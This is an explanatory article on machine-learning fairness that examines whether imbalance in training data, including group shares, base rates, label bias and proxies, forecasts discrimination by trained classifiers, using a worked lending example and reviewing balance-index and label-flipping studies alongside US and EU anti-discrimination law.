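# Does imbalance in training data predict discrimination by trained models, and how much bias arises in training?

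## Datasets, models and differences between groups

Machine learning builds decision rules from records of past cases instead of having people write the rules by hand. Banks use the resulting models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read X-rays. Such models often favour some groups of people over others, or make more mistakes about some groups. A common explanation is that the training data were unbalanced, with too few women, dark-skinned patients or minority applicants. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the US standards institute NIST, both of which treat the representation of groups in data as central to preventing discrimination. Whether the explanation holds depends on what "unbalanced" means and how we measure the difference between groups.

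### A lender with 1,000 records

A lender might have records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Each record holds features, such as income and existing debts, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the lender wants to predict. The label is positive if the applicant repaid and negative if the applicant defaulted. These records are the training set. A training program searches them for a rule that predicts the labels from the features. This rule is a classifier, a model that sorts each new applicant into "approve" or "refuse".

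Two programs are therefore involved. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) call the one that learns from the data the trainer and the one that scores applicants the screener, and they complain that people often overlook the distinction. Here, "learner" means everything on the trainer's side: the algorithm, the architecture, the objective it optimises, its settings and the point at which training stops.

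A classifier can do well on its training set just by fitting chance patterns in those records, so the lender checks it on a test set, a batch of records kept out of training. Suppose this batch holds another 1,000 applicants, again 800 from A and 200 from B, and the lender gave all of them a loan and so knows who repaid. Real lenders refuse some applicants. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a trainer can learn only from people whose outcome somebody observed, so past refusals limit what a later model can learn.

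Group membership is the protected attribute in this example, meaning a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not be a reason for worse treatment. US credit law covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) also lists income from public assistance and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law.

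In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call deleting the protected attribute from the records ineffective because other features, known as proxies, can reveal it alone or in combination. In a segregated city, for example, an applicant's neighbourhood and high school may identify race about as well as a box on the form would.

### Three ways to measure a disparity

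In both the training set and the test set, 600 of the 800 applicants from group A repaid, as did 120 of the 200 from group B. The base rate, the share of a group whose recorded outcome is positive, is 75% in A and 60% in B. These numbers are invented but similar to those in the German credit data, a popular benchmark that Ceccon and colleagues describe. Applicants over 25 make up 81% of its records. About 73% of them count as good risks, compared with 58% of the younger applicants.

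The table shows what two models would have decided on the test set. The scorecard predicts repayment about equally well in both groups. The lottery model makes the same decisions as the scorecard for group A, but approves 145 of the 200 applicants from group B, chosen at random. The lottery model's counts are expected values.

| | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused | Approval rate | True positive rate | Accuracy |
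|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both models | 540 | 60 | 40 | 160 | 72.5% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Group B, scorecard | 108 | 12 | 16 | 64 | 62% | 90% | 86% |
| Group B, lottery model | 87 | 33 | 58 | 22 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 54.5% |

A disparity is any measured difference between groups in a model's decisions or errors. Three of them come straight from the table:

- The demographic parity difference compares approval rates. For the scorecard it is 580/800 − 124/200, or 10.5 percentage points.
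- The equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, meaning the share of people who repaid that the model would have approved. For the scorecard it is 540/600 − 108/120, which is zero.
- The accuracy difference compares the share of correct decisions of both kinds. For the scorecard it is 700/800 − 172/200, or 1.5 points.

All three subtract B from A, so a positive number means that A does better. Ceccon and colleagues use this order for demographic parity and equal opportunity. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, subtract A from B, so readers comparing papers need to check the sign.

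The scorecard is perfectly fair by equal opportunity but not by demographic parity. The lottery model has a demographic parity difference of zero, but its equal opportunity difference is 17.5 points and its accuracy difference is 33 points. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would prefer the lottery, although it turns away 33 people in group B who would have repaid and approves 58 who would not. Hardt and colleagues warned of this pattern, in which a lender picks qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. They add that it can arise naturally when a group has little or no training data.

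The conflict between the measures is a matter of arithmetic. Write *b* for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the model approves. Then

approval rate = TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*).

The scorecard has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, so the gap in approvals is (0.90 − 0.20) × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.105. This is the 10.5-point gap found above, and it comes entirely from the difference in base rates. If a model has equal error rates in two groups with different base rates, it can approve both groups at the same rate only when its TPR equals its FPR, which means its decisions are unrelated to who will repay. Brzezinski and colleagues note that many fairness measures are mutually exclusive in this way.

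The best measure to use depends on how far the labels can be trusted. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it would rule out even a perfect model, which in the loan example would approve exactly the 75% of one group and the 60% of the other who repay. That objection assumes that the repayment records are correct. If they understate repayment in group B, a model that reproduces them exactly has a measured equal opportunity difference of zero but still refuses people in group B who would repay. Ceccon and colleagues find demographic parity most useful where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain, as in hiring or criminal justice. They favour equal opportunity where labels are reasonably accurate and a missed positive does great harm, as in medicine. Accuracy is the crudest of the three measures because it treats refusing someone who would repay and approving someone who would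 default as the same mistake.

Measurements are also less precise for small groups. One changed decision among group B's 120 repayers moves that group's true positive rate by 0.8 percentage points, while it takes five changed decisions to move group A's rate by the same amount.

### Four things people call imbalance

When somebody calls a dataset unbalanced, they may mean any of the following.

- Unequal group shares: one group supplies more of the examples than another. The lender's records are 80% A and 20% B.
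- Unequal base rates: the recorded outcome is positive more often in one group. In the lender's records, 75% of A repaid and 60% of B.
- Label bias: recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group. Suppose a clerk at the branch that serves group B marks 24 of its 120 repayers as defaulters. The group's recorded base rate drops from 60% to 48%.
- Skewed associations: a group appears together with some concept more often than other groups do. A collection of captioned photographs could show 500 women and 500 men, and women could still appear in 90 of the 100 pictures captioned "nurse".

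A gap in base rates is an association between a group and the label. The wider term "association" is useful for text and images, where a model can learn links between a group and thousands of concepts that nobody chose as a label. "Class imbalance" refers to the mix of positive and negative outcomes in the whole dataset, regardless of group. Brzezinski and colleagues treat it separately from the protected group's share of the data. In the loan data, 72% of outcomes are positive and group B makes up 20% of the dataset.

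These conditions are only loosely related in real datasets, as three of those tabulated by Ceccon and colleagues show. An employment dataset called Folktables is 89% white, yet its base rates are fairly close, at 57% for white people and 50% for everyone else. A dataset on violent crime has a more even split between groups, 58% to 42%, but base rates of 73% and 18%. A collection of chest X-rays has nearly equal group sizes and nearly equal base rates. The employment data would score worst of the three on a balance index, a single number for how evenly examples are spread over groups, but the crime data has the largest difference in base rates.

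Correcting one kind of imbalance can leave the others in place or add to the damage. Suppose the lender makes the groups equal in size by collecting records on 600 more applicants from group B through the same careless clerk. The number of repayers wrongly marked as defaulters then rises from 24 to 96, and B's recorded base rate is still 48%.

The recorded base rates alone also don't show whether a gap is real. Ceccon and colleagues describe arrest records as skewed because police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, and medical records as skewed because people with poor access to care go undiagnosed. A gap can also come from the choice of label. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a data-entry firm that measures its workers by hours at the desk rather than by the amount of data they enter. Differences in home life could then produce a gap between men and women that might not appear if the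 firm measured the amount of data entered.

### Disparity and unlawful discrimination

The scorecard's 10.5-point gap does not by itself show that the lender broke the law. A gap can come from a rule that uses the protected attribute, a badly chosen outcome, the available features, careless optimisation or real differences in circumstances between the groups. Kleinberg and colleagues treat telling these causes apart as the central problem of discrimination law.

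American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker acts on the protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens one group disproportionately without adequate justification. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a disparate-impact claim resting on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that causes that disparity.

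For lending, the law on disparate impact is now in dispute. In its April 2026 rule, the CFPB concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal statute against discrimination in credit, does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Federal regulators had interpreted the statute as authorising them since 1977, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. Two civil-society groups sued in October 2026 to block the change, as Rouzer (2026) announced for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

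EU law retains a test based on effects. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) forbids indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin. The text reproduced by Better Regulation defines this as an apparently neutral practice that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means are appropriate and necessary. Whether a given gap between groups is lawful can therefore vary by jurisdiction and by lender.

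### Forecasting a disparity and causing one

The common claim that unbalanced data lead to discriminatory models raises two questions. Does a measured imbalance predict a disparity between groups in models trained on the data? And does that disparity change when a different learning algorithm is trained on the same data?

To test whether imbalance forecasts disparities, a researcher measures the imbalance in many datasets, trains a model on each, and checks whether the more unbalanced datasets yield larger disparities. A good forecast is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Among fifty lenders, for example, those with few customers from group B might also keep poor records on them. A small share of B would then forecast a large gap in approvals, and a regulator could sensibly use that share to decide whom to inspect first. But a lender that recruited more customers from B without improving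 its records might not narrow the gap, because errors in the records caused it.

To show that training data causes discrimination, a researcher has to change the data and keep everything else the same. Ceccon and colleagues delete some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or flip some of its positive labels to negative, and then retrain the model. They test on a random sample of the original data, and they repeat each run ten times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. In the loan example, the deletion method would mean removing 160 of the 200 B records from the training set and testing the new model on the same 1,000 applicants as the old one.

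Leaving the test set unchanged matters because the measures depend on the make-up of the data. Brzezinski and colleagues generated every possible table of decisions for 56 people, more than 553 million in all, without training a model. Equal opportunity changed more with the mix of positive and negative outcomes than the accuracy difference did. If a researcher altered the test set along with the training set, some of the change in measured bias could come from the measure rather than the model.

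A weakness of these experiments is that deleting records at random does not reproduce the way people go missing from real data. For example, the members of group B who never applied for a loan may differ from those who did.

The second question, how much bias arises in training, calls for holding the records fixed and changing the learner. Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to expect this change to make little difference. They write that once people have chosen the outcome, the candidate features and the training data, the screener is "in some sense the inevitable byproduct of statistical principles", though they allow that a designer could optimise badly and so help some groups and hurt others. If they are right, two competent learners given the lender's 1,000 records should produce much the same gap between A and B. Yet a learner that picked up the patterns in group A and found nothing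 usable in the 200 records from B could behave much like the lottery model, even though another learner produced the scorecard from the same records.

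## Imbalance indices and how well they forecast unfairness

In *A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk*, Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati (2021) proposed using counts from the training data to warn of discrimination before a model is trained. They compute a balance index between 0 and 1 for each protected attribute and treat a low value as a risk factor. Their proposal extends ISO/IEC 25012, an international data quality standard whose 15 characteristics include completeness but not balance, and draws on ISO 31000, a risk management standard. They want people, rather than a corrective algorithm, to decide how low is too low and what to do about it.

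A signal like this would be useful to regulators because they can inspect a table of records before a system has made any decisions. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Training data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Under the text adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date. Article 10 does not specify an index or threshold, and representative data need not be balanced. If 80% of the people who apply to the lender belong to group A, a training set that is 80% A represents them well, but it scores lower than an evenly split set on every balance index.

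### Four balance indices

The Turin researchers use four indices, scaled so that 1 means groups of equal size and values near 0 mean strong imbalance. In the table, *m* is the number of groups, *f* is a group's share of the records, and Σ is a sum over all groups.

| Index | Formula | Two groups, 80/20 | Five groups, one empty and four equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | *m*/(*m* − 1) × (1 − Σ*f*²) | 0.64 | 0.94 |
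| Shannon | −(Σ *f* ln *f*) / ln *m* | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Simpson | (1/Σ*f*² − 1) / (*m* − 1) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Imbalance ratio | smallest *f* / largest *f* | 0.25 | 0 |

For the lender's records, Σ*f*² is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The remaining 0.32 is the chance that two records drawn at random, with replacement, come from different groups. The Gini index is twice this chance, because the chance can't exceed 0.5 with two groups. The Simpson index is 1/0.68 − 1, where 1/0.68 = 1.47 is the number of equal-sized groups that would give the same Σ*f*². The Shannon index is the entropy of the shares, a measure of uncertainty about the group of a randomly chosen record, divided by the highest entropy possible with two groups. The imbalance ratio is 0.2/0.8.

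These formulas can be checked against published figures. One dataset that Vetrò and colleagues examined is COMPAS, which holds risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida. For the defendants' sex, they report a Gini index of 0.61, a Shannon index of 0.70 and a Simpson index of 0.44, all of which fit a split of about 81 to 19. They also report an imbalance ratio of 0.05, but that split gives about 0.23, so the printed value looks like a mistake.

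With two groups, all four indices rise steadily with the smaller group's share, so they rank datasets in the same order and the choice of index affects only where to put the cut-off. With more groups, they can disagree badly. The last column of the table describes a dataset that is missing one group entirely, yet its Gini index is still 0.94. Its imbalance ratio is 0, but so is that of any dataset with one empty category, no matter how evenly the others are filled. When Vetrò and colleagues compared the indices with their own judgement of artificial distributions, the imbalance ratio matched their judgement 88% of the time and the Gini and Shannon indices 58%.

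None of the four indices depends on which group is small. A lender with 80% of its records from group B would get the same scores as one with 80% from group A.

### Thirty comparisons in six datasets

Vetrò and colleagues then looked for a link between balance and disparity in six public datasets. Two cover reoffending (COMPAS and young offenders in Catalonia), two cover credit (card holders in Taiwan and the German loans), one covers American census incomes, and one covers Portuguese pupils' grades in two subjects. With the two subjects counted as separate datasets, there were 30 pairs of a dataset and a protected attribute.

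The reoffending data came with risk scores. For the other datasets, the researchers trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. They used 70% of the records for training and measured disparities on the other 30%. They took the absolute size of each difference, so the results don't show which group was worse off. For attributes with more than two categories, they averaged the differences over every pair of categories.

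The next table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1. A negative value means that less balanced attributes tended to have larger disparities, as expected under the proposal.

| Measure of disparity | Gini | Shannon | Simpson | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | −0.28 | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.51 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.67 |
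| Difference in false positive rates | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.29 |

The imbalance ratio did best on all three measures, and its correlation of −0.67 with the equal opportunity difference is fairly strong. Some individual cases fit well. In the German loans, foreign-worker status has an imbalance ratio of 0.04 and an equal opportunity difference of 53 percentage points, while sex in the Taiwanese data has a ratio of 0.65 and a difference of 1 point. Other cases fit poorly. The split between young men and women in the Catalan data is lopsided, with a Gini index of 0.44, but the demographic parity difference is only 2 points. Pupils' ages in the mathematics data are more balanced, with a Gini index of 0.89, but the demographic parity difference is 46 points.

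The strong correlations may arise partly because the comparison mixes attributes with very different numbers of categories. The Catalan data divide 4,753 young people among 35 countries of origin, and most of them come from just a few, so the imbalance ratio is near zero. The reported disparity is an average over 595 pairs of countries, many of which include very few people. Rates calculated from so few people vary widely by chance, so an attribute like this will show large gaps as well as low balance, whatever the model does.

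Datasets that differ in balance also differ in many other ways, such as base rates, so the Turin group's later studies changed the balance within a dataset.

### Changing the balance on purpose

In *Detecting Discrimination Risk in Automated Decision-Making Systems with Balance Measures*, Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2021) varied the mix of education levels in the data on the Taiwanese card holders. They resampled the data into five patterns, ranging from categories of equal size to categories each twice the size of the next. This gave 2,500 versions of the dataset, and they trained a logistic regression on each.

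The link nearly vanished, with correlations between the indices and the disparities ranging from −0.02 to −0.10. Even the strongest accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranks. The average disparity was much the same under four of the five patterns and somewhat higher under the most uneven one. The spread changed more, as uneven data produced some models with small disparities and some with large ones, up to 23 points for equal opportunity. Mecati and colleagues still concluded that balance can reveal the risk of unfairness, because nearly all the correlations were negative and statistically significant. With 2,500 runs, though, a correlation can be significant but too weak to be of much use in judging a single dataset.

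In the same experiment, the disparities depended on which group was small, which the indices don't measure. For each uneven pattern, the researchers rotated which education levels were scarce. The indices stayed practically constant, as their formulas require, while the disparities varied irregularly.

The following year the group studied sex, an attribute with two recorded categories, in *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures* (Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano, 2022). They resampled each of five datasets at nine levels of balance, with the rarer sex making up from about 1% to 50% of the records. They used 100 random seeds at each level, which produced 4,500 datasets, and again trained a logistic regression on each. Disparities were higher mainly when a balance index fell below roughly 0.15, or in a few cases 0.5. Above that, more balance did little to reduce disparities, and some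 rose slightly as the data approached an even split.

Mecati and colleagues suggested tentative warning levels: a Gini index below 0.4, a Shannon index below 0.5, a Simpson index below 0.3 or an imbalance ratio below 0.15. For two groups, each level corresponds to a minority share of about 11 to 13%, so the lender's 20% would not trigger any of the warnings.

### Gaps that come from a small test group

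The rise in disparity at very low balance was much weaker in the Taiwanese data and the American census data, and for three of the five measures it was absent. Those two datasets have 30,000 and 32,561 records, while the other three have between 395 and 1,000.

This may simply be due to chance. The researchers resampled each dataset before splitting it into training and test records, so every test set was as skewed as its training set. When the rarer sex makes up 1% of the data, a 300-person test set from the German loans data includes about three people of that sex. A test set from the mathematics data would include about one.

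A model that approves 70% of each sex in the long run has no real disparity, but its approval rates in a test set will still differ by chance. If the German test set holds 150 people of each sex, the average gap is about 4 percentage points. If it holds three people of one sex and 297 of the other, the average gap is about 21 points. In the Taiwanese data, a test set with the same 1% share has 90 people of the rarer sex among 9,000, and the average gap is about 4 points. Because the studies record only the size of a gap, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. The measured disparity therefore grows as the balance falls, even if the model never changes, and it grows most in small datasets.

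Chance may not explain the whole pattern, since a model that sees very few women in training may well make more mistakes about women. Experiments that keep the test sample fixed, like those of Ceccon and colleagues, can separate this effect from chance, but experiments that shrink a group in training and testing together can't.

The fairness measures themselves also make unfairness harder to forecast. In one extreme case among the decision tables that Brzezinski and colleagues generated, each group has just one positive outcome, so the equal opportunity difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. It is undefined if a group has no positives, which happens more often as the group shrinks. Demographic parity and accuracy differences keep a wide range of values, but their distributions still shift with the mix of outcomes and the group sizes.

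They also trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the American census data. In one series, they varied the share of women from 1% to 99% while keeping half of each sex high earners. In the other, they varied the share of high earners over the same range while keeping the number of men and women equal, so balance indices for sex would have stayed at 1. Brzezinski and colleagues report that the fairness measures changed much less with group size than with the mix of outcomes. When high earners were rare, the equal opportunity difference became unstable from one run to the next. Differences in positive predictive value, the share of people predicted to be high earners who really are, were even less stable.

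### Thresholds that overestimate the risk

Mecati, Adrignola and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Imbalance Thresholds in Input Data*, tried to find a rule for when a dataset's imbalance should cause concern. They set a minimum for the dataset's balance and a maximum for the trained model's disparity. The rule flags any dataset below the minimum. Flagging a dataset is correct if the model's disparity exceeds the maximum, and not flagging it is correct if the disparity does not.

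The study used seven datasets, including new ones on drug use and heart disease, for eight prediction tasks. It is the first in the series to compare algorithms. The researchers used four, all at their default settings: logistic regression; a support vector machine, which separates the two outcomes by the widest possible margin; a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees; and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which bases each prediction on the labels of the most similar records. They chose the limits in one round of classifications and tested them in a second. Each round comprised 14,400 classifications for sex and 27,200 for attributes with several categories, such as education or ethnicity.

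The averages below come from the second round. The last row restates the study's specificity, the share of fair outputs that raised no alarm.

| | Sex | Attributes with several categories |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms and silences that were correct | 70% | 55% |
| Alarms that were correct | 85% | 80% |
| Models above the ceiling whose data raised an alarm | 75% | 60% |
| Models below the ceiling whose data raised an alarm | 70% | 65% |

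The figure of 85% for correct alarms is high because most models exceeded the ceiling, whether or not their data raised an alarm. Working back from the averages, about 84% of the models did so for sex and about 81% for the other attributes. The last two rows show that the data behind unfair models raised an alarm only slightly more often than the data behind fair ones for sex, and less often for attributes with several categories. A rule that flagged every dataset would have been right more often than the thresholds were.

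Mecati and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds tend to overestimate risk and suggest that this could suit a cautious approach. The thresholds were strict. For sex, the maximum gap allowed was between 0 and 10 percentage points, and chance can easily produce a larger gap in a small test set. The minimum index value was 0.8 or higher for three of the indices and about 0.6 for the imbalance ratio. The lender's 80/20 split falls below the minimum on every index, although it passed all the warning levels the group had suggested earlier the same year.

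How well an index predicted unfairness depended heavily on the measure of disparity. For sex, the correlations with the equal opportunity difference were between −0.34 and −0.40, and those with differences in positive predictive value were similar, but the correlation with the demographic parity difference was 0.01. The loan example suggests why. The formula for the scorecard's gap in approvals doesn't include the groups' shares, so changing group B's size doesn't change the gap.

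For attributes with several categories, no negative correlation was stronger than −0.05, and a few correlations were weakly positive, up to 0.13. The correlation in the original six-dataset comparison was much stronger, at −0.67.

The choice of index made almost no difference for sex, as one would expect with two groups. With several categories, thresholds based on the imbalance ratio were right about 63% of the time and those based on the Gini index about 50%. Accuracy also varied by algorithm, but the ranking wasn't consistent. For sex, the thresholds were right most often with nearest neighbours, at about 70%. For the other attributes, they were right most often with random forests, at about 60%, and least often with logistic regression, at 51%.

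### Combining attributes and outcomes

A dataset can have enough women and enough people with little schooling but still have few women with little schooling. In her doctoral thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *A Study on Data Imbalance*, Mecati (2023) tested whether the indices work on such intersections. She combined two sexes with four education levels in the Taiwanese credit data to form eight groups, and again resampled the data and trained logistic regressions.

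The correlations between the balance of the eight groups and the disparities among them were all negative, from −0.14 to −0.29. They were weak but more consistent than in the earlier work on education alone.

Mecati also examined how much sex and education, measured separately, reveal about the eight groups that combine them. They mostly captured the balance of the combined groups. Their Gini indices together explained 94% of the variation in the combined Gini index, although the figure for the imbalance ratio was 54%. They captured disparities less well, explaining between 39% and 63% of the variation, depending on the measure. An auditor who checks sex and education only separately can therefore miss gaps between the combined groups.

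In a further experiment, Mecati included the outcome in the index by counting men who defaulted, men who paid, women who defaulted and women who paid, instead of just men and women. This did not consistently improve the forecasts of disparity, even though the four counts contain the base rates. For sex, the correlation improved slightly for differences in predictive value but worsened for demographic parity, equal opportunity and false positives. For education, the correlations for those last three measures became positive, so better balance went with larger gaps. For the eight combined groups, the pattern was the same with three of the indices and reversed with the imbalance ratio.

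The formulas help explain this result, because each index uses the sizes of the cells and ignores their labels. The lender's four cells hold 600 repayers and 200 defaulters from group A, and 120 repayers and 80 defaulters from group B. If group B instead had 80 repayers and 120 defaulters, its repayment rate would fall from 60% to 40% and the gap between the groups would widen from 15 to 35 percentage points, but every index would keep the same value.

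### Measuring the gap in recorded outcomes

One can measure the gap in base rates directly. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, compared the gap in favourable labels in the training data with the gap in favourable predictions by the trained model. In the loan example, these gaps are the 15-point difference in base rates and the 10.5-point difference in approvals. They repeated the comparison with ratios instead of differences and got similar results.

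Their five datasets gave eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They trained logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and AdaBoost, which builds a series of simple models, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones misclassified. They evaluated each type of model on 50 random splits per combination, for a total of 1,600 evaluations. To vary the data, they trained on a random 60% of the available training records, the smallest share at which the models were usually as accurate as when trained on all of them.

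The table shows some of the correlations for logistic regression. Here a positive value means that the label gap forecasts the model's gap.

| Dataset and attribute | Trained on 60% of the records | Trained on all the records |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| German loans, age | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| Census income, race | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.03 | −0.11 |

The forecast was useful for COMPAS but not for the bank data, and its usefulness also depended on the algorithm. With 60% of the census records, the correlation was −0.15 for decision trees and 0.30 for logistic regression. In most cases the correlation weakened as the training set grew. Shome and colleagues conclude that with enough data a model can overcome some of the bias in its labels.

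The experiment's design is another possible explanation. When a model trains on all the available records, one random split resembles the next, and the label gap hardly varies from run to run, so a forecast based on it can't do well. The random splits may also produce the negative values. A record left out of the training set goes into the test set, so a split with an unusually large label gap in training has an unusually small one in testing. The model's predictions on that test set may then show a smaller gap too, even though nothing in training made the model fairer.

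Either way, these correlations describe small fluctuations within a dataset. A regulator would care more about whether a lender with a 30-point gap in its records will get a more unequal model than one with a 5-point gap, and we can't infer that from these correlations.

Another part of the study varied the number of features. The correlations here were weak and of mixed sign, between −0.27 and 0.30. Adding income or education to a model's inputs changes what it can learn and can alter who gets approved, but it doesn't change the label gap, which is based on labels alone.

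Shome and colleagues' metric is too narrow to support their further claim that a model can't become biased against a group if its training data are unbiased. If 70% of each group repaid, the label gap is zero, but a model trained with few records from one group could behave like the lottery model.

### Predicting bias from other properties of a dataset

In *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*, Dai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to predict bias from a much longer list of pre-training measures than just balance and label gaps. They wanted a method for numerical data that didn't require experts to name the vulnerable groups in advance.

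They generated artificial datasets of 2,000 to 20,000 records and marked regions in them to represent sensitive groups. The regions were either scattered patches or connected areas, with a chosen size and rate of positive labels. For each dataset they computed 51 meta-features, which are summary statistics of the whole dataset. Some measure how much the classes overlap or how strongly the features depend on one another. Others measure how well very simple classifiers perform or how large a decision tree grows. They then trained a second layer of models to predict three bias scores from the meta-features.

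Dai and colleagues examined which properties these predictions relied on. The most useful property for predicting the score they call disparate parity was the number of features that would be equivalent for the task. Removing it raised the typical prediction error by only 0.3%, and removing the next most useful property as well raised it by 0.5%. Predictions of the equal opportunity score relied on many properties, especially the strength of the association between features and labels.

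Predictions of their third score, group fairness, relied heavily on the average share of a decision tree's leaves (its end points) that belong to each class. The researchers suspect that this property stands in for the number of classes, which seems to affect the score strongly. When they removed it, the error rose by 1.2% and the predictions relied on the entropy of the labels instead. When they removed label entropy too, the error rose by 2.6%. Many of the 51 properties evidently carry overlapping information, so a high rank for one of them is weak evidence that it causes bias.

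The list of 51 properties includes an entropy and an imbalance ratio, but both are calculated from outcomes. None of the properties measures the share of people in a protected group.

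## Missing people, biased labels and proxies compared

Ceccon and colleagues damaged datasets in one way at a time to separate the effects of missing people from those of poor records. Forecasts made across datasets can't separate the two. Removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data usually changed the disparity little. But turning the group's positive labels into negative ones often changed it a lot, especially when group membership was easy to guess from the other features.

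### Damage to the training data only

The experiments use five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. The tabular datasets are Adult (American census incomes), COMPAS, violent crime, Folktables and German loans. The image datasets are chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of photographs of skin conditions. The experiments use Adult twice, once with sex as the protected attribute and once with marital status, so there are eight pairs of dataset and attribute.

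For each pair, the researchers deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group, or flipped 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels, and left the test sample unchanged. The lender's careless clerk made the equivalent of a 20% flip by marking 24 of group B's 120 repayers as defaulters. The researchers trained logistic regressions, random forests and support vector machines on the tables, and a neural network on each image collection. No model received the protected attribute as an input.

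The table gives the equal opportunity difference in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Tabular results are for logistic regression. A dagger marks a statistically significant change from the undamaged data. The last column, explained below, shows how well the other features reveal the group.

| Dataset and attribute | Undamaged | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
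|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH X-rays, sex | 1 | 6† | 9† | 48† | 1.00 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29† | 43† | 63† | 0.99 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67† | 0.98 |
| Adult, sex | 8 | 21† | 21† | 55† | 0.93 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16† | 28† | 0.89 |
| German loans, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25† | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

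Complete removal raised the disparity significantly in only two cases, Adult by sex and the X-rays. Partial removal had even less effect. Deleting 80% of the women from Adult raised the disparity from 8 points to 9. Women then made up less than 9% of the training records, which is low enough to trigger every warning threshold the Turin group had suggested for its balance indices.

A model can work for people missing from its training data if the same features predict the outcome in the same way for everyone. If income and debts predict repayment equally well in both of the lender's groups, 800 records from group A are enough to learn the rule, and 200 more from group B hardly change it.

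Removing a group from the training data can even help that group. In the Adult dataset, 45% of married people have incomes above $50,000, compared with only 7% of unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more often. That model correctly identified 37% of the unmarried high earners, compared with 29% for the model trained on everyone.

Removing women had the opposite effect. The model found 41% of female high earners, down from 53%. One possible reason is that the Adult records state each person's position in the household. A model trained only on men can learn that husbands tend to earn more, but it has almost no examples of wives.

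For logistic regression and the image networks, flipping a given share of a group's positive labels left a disparity at least as large as deleting the same share of its members, except in one case on COMPAS, where removing the whole group gave 16 points and flipping all its positive labels gave 15. Deleting 20% of the women in the X-ray data raised the disparity from 1 point to 4, while flipping 20% of their positive labels raised it to 9. Flipping all their positive labels reduced the share of women with a disease whom the model identified from 44% to 3%.

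A check on overall performance could easily miss such damage. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped all the positive labels of women in the Adult dataset, women's true positive rate fell from 53% to 5%, but balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) fell only from 77% to 73%.

### How proxies turn wrong labels into a disparity

The researchers measured proxies by training a second classifier to guess the protected attribute from the main model's features. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the features separate the groups perfectly. The score was 0.998 for sex in the X-rays and 0.68 for race in Folktables.

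Suppose 500 of the lender's applicants have good incomes, 400 from group A and 100 from group B, and 90% of each group repaid. The clerk marks half of the 90 repayers from B as defaulters. If nothing in the records reveals the group, the model can only learn one repayment rate for all 500, which is (360 + 45)/500, or 81%. A lender that approves anyone above 50% still approves all 500. If the records include a neighbourhood that reveals the group, the model can learn separate rates of 90% for A and 45% for B, and the lender refuses all 100 applicants from B.

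The experiments broadly fit this account. Across the eight pairs, the rank correlation between proxy strength and the rise in disparity when all positives are flipped is about 0.85. Ceccon and colleagues also removed features from Adult and Folktables one by one, starting with the one most correlated with the protected attribute. The fewer proxies remained, the less the disparity grew as they flipped more labels. This second test is harder to interpret, because deleting features also leaves the model with less information about the outcome, and a model with no features would treat everyone alike.

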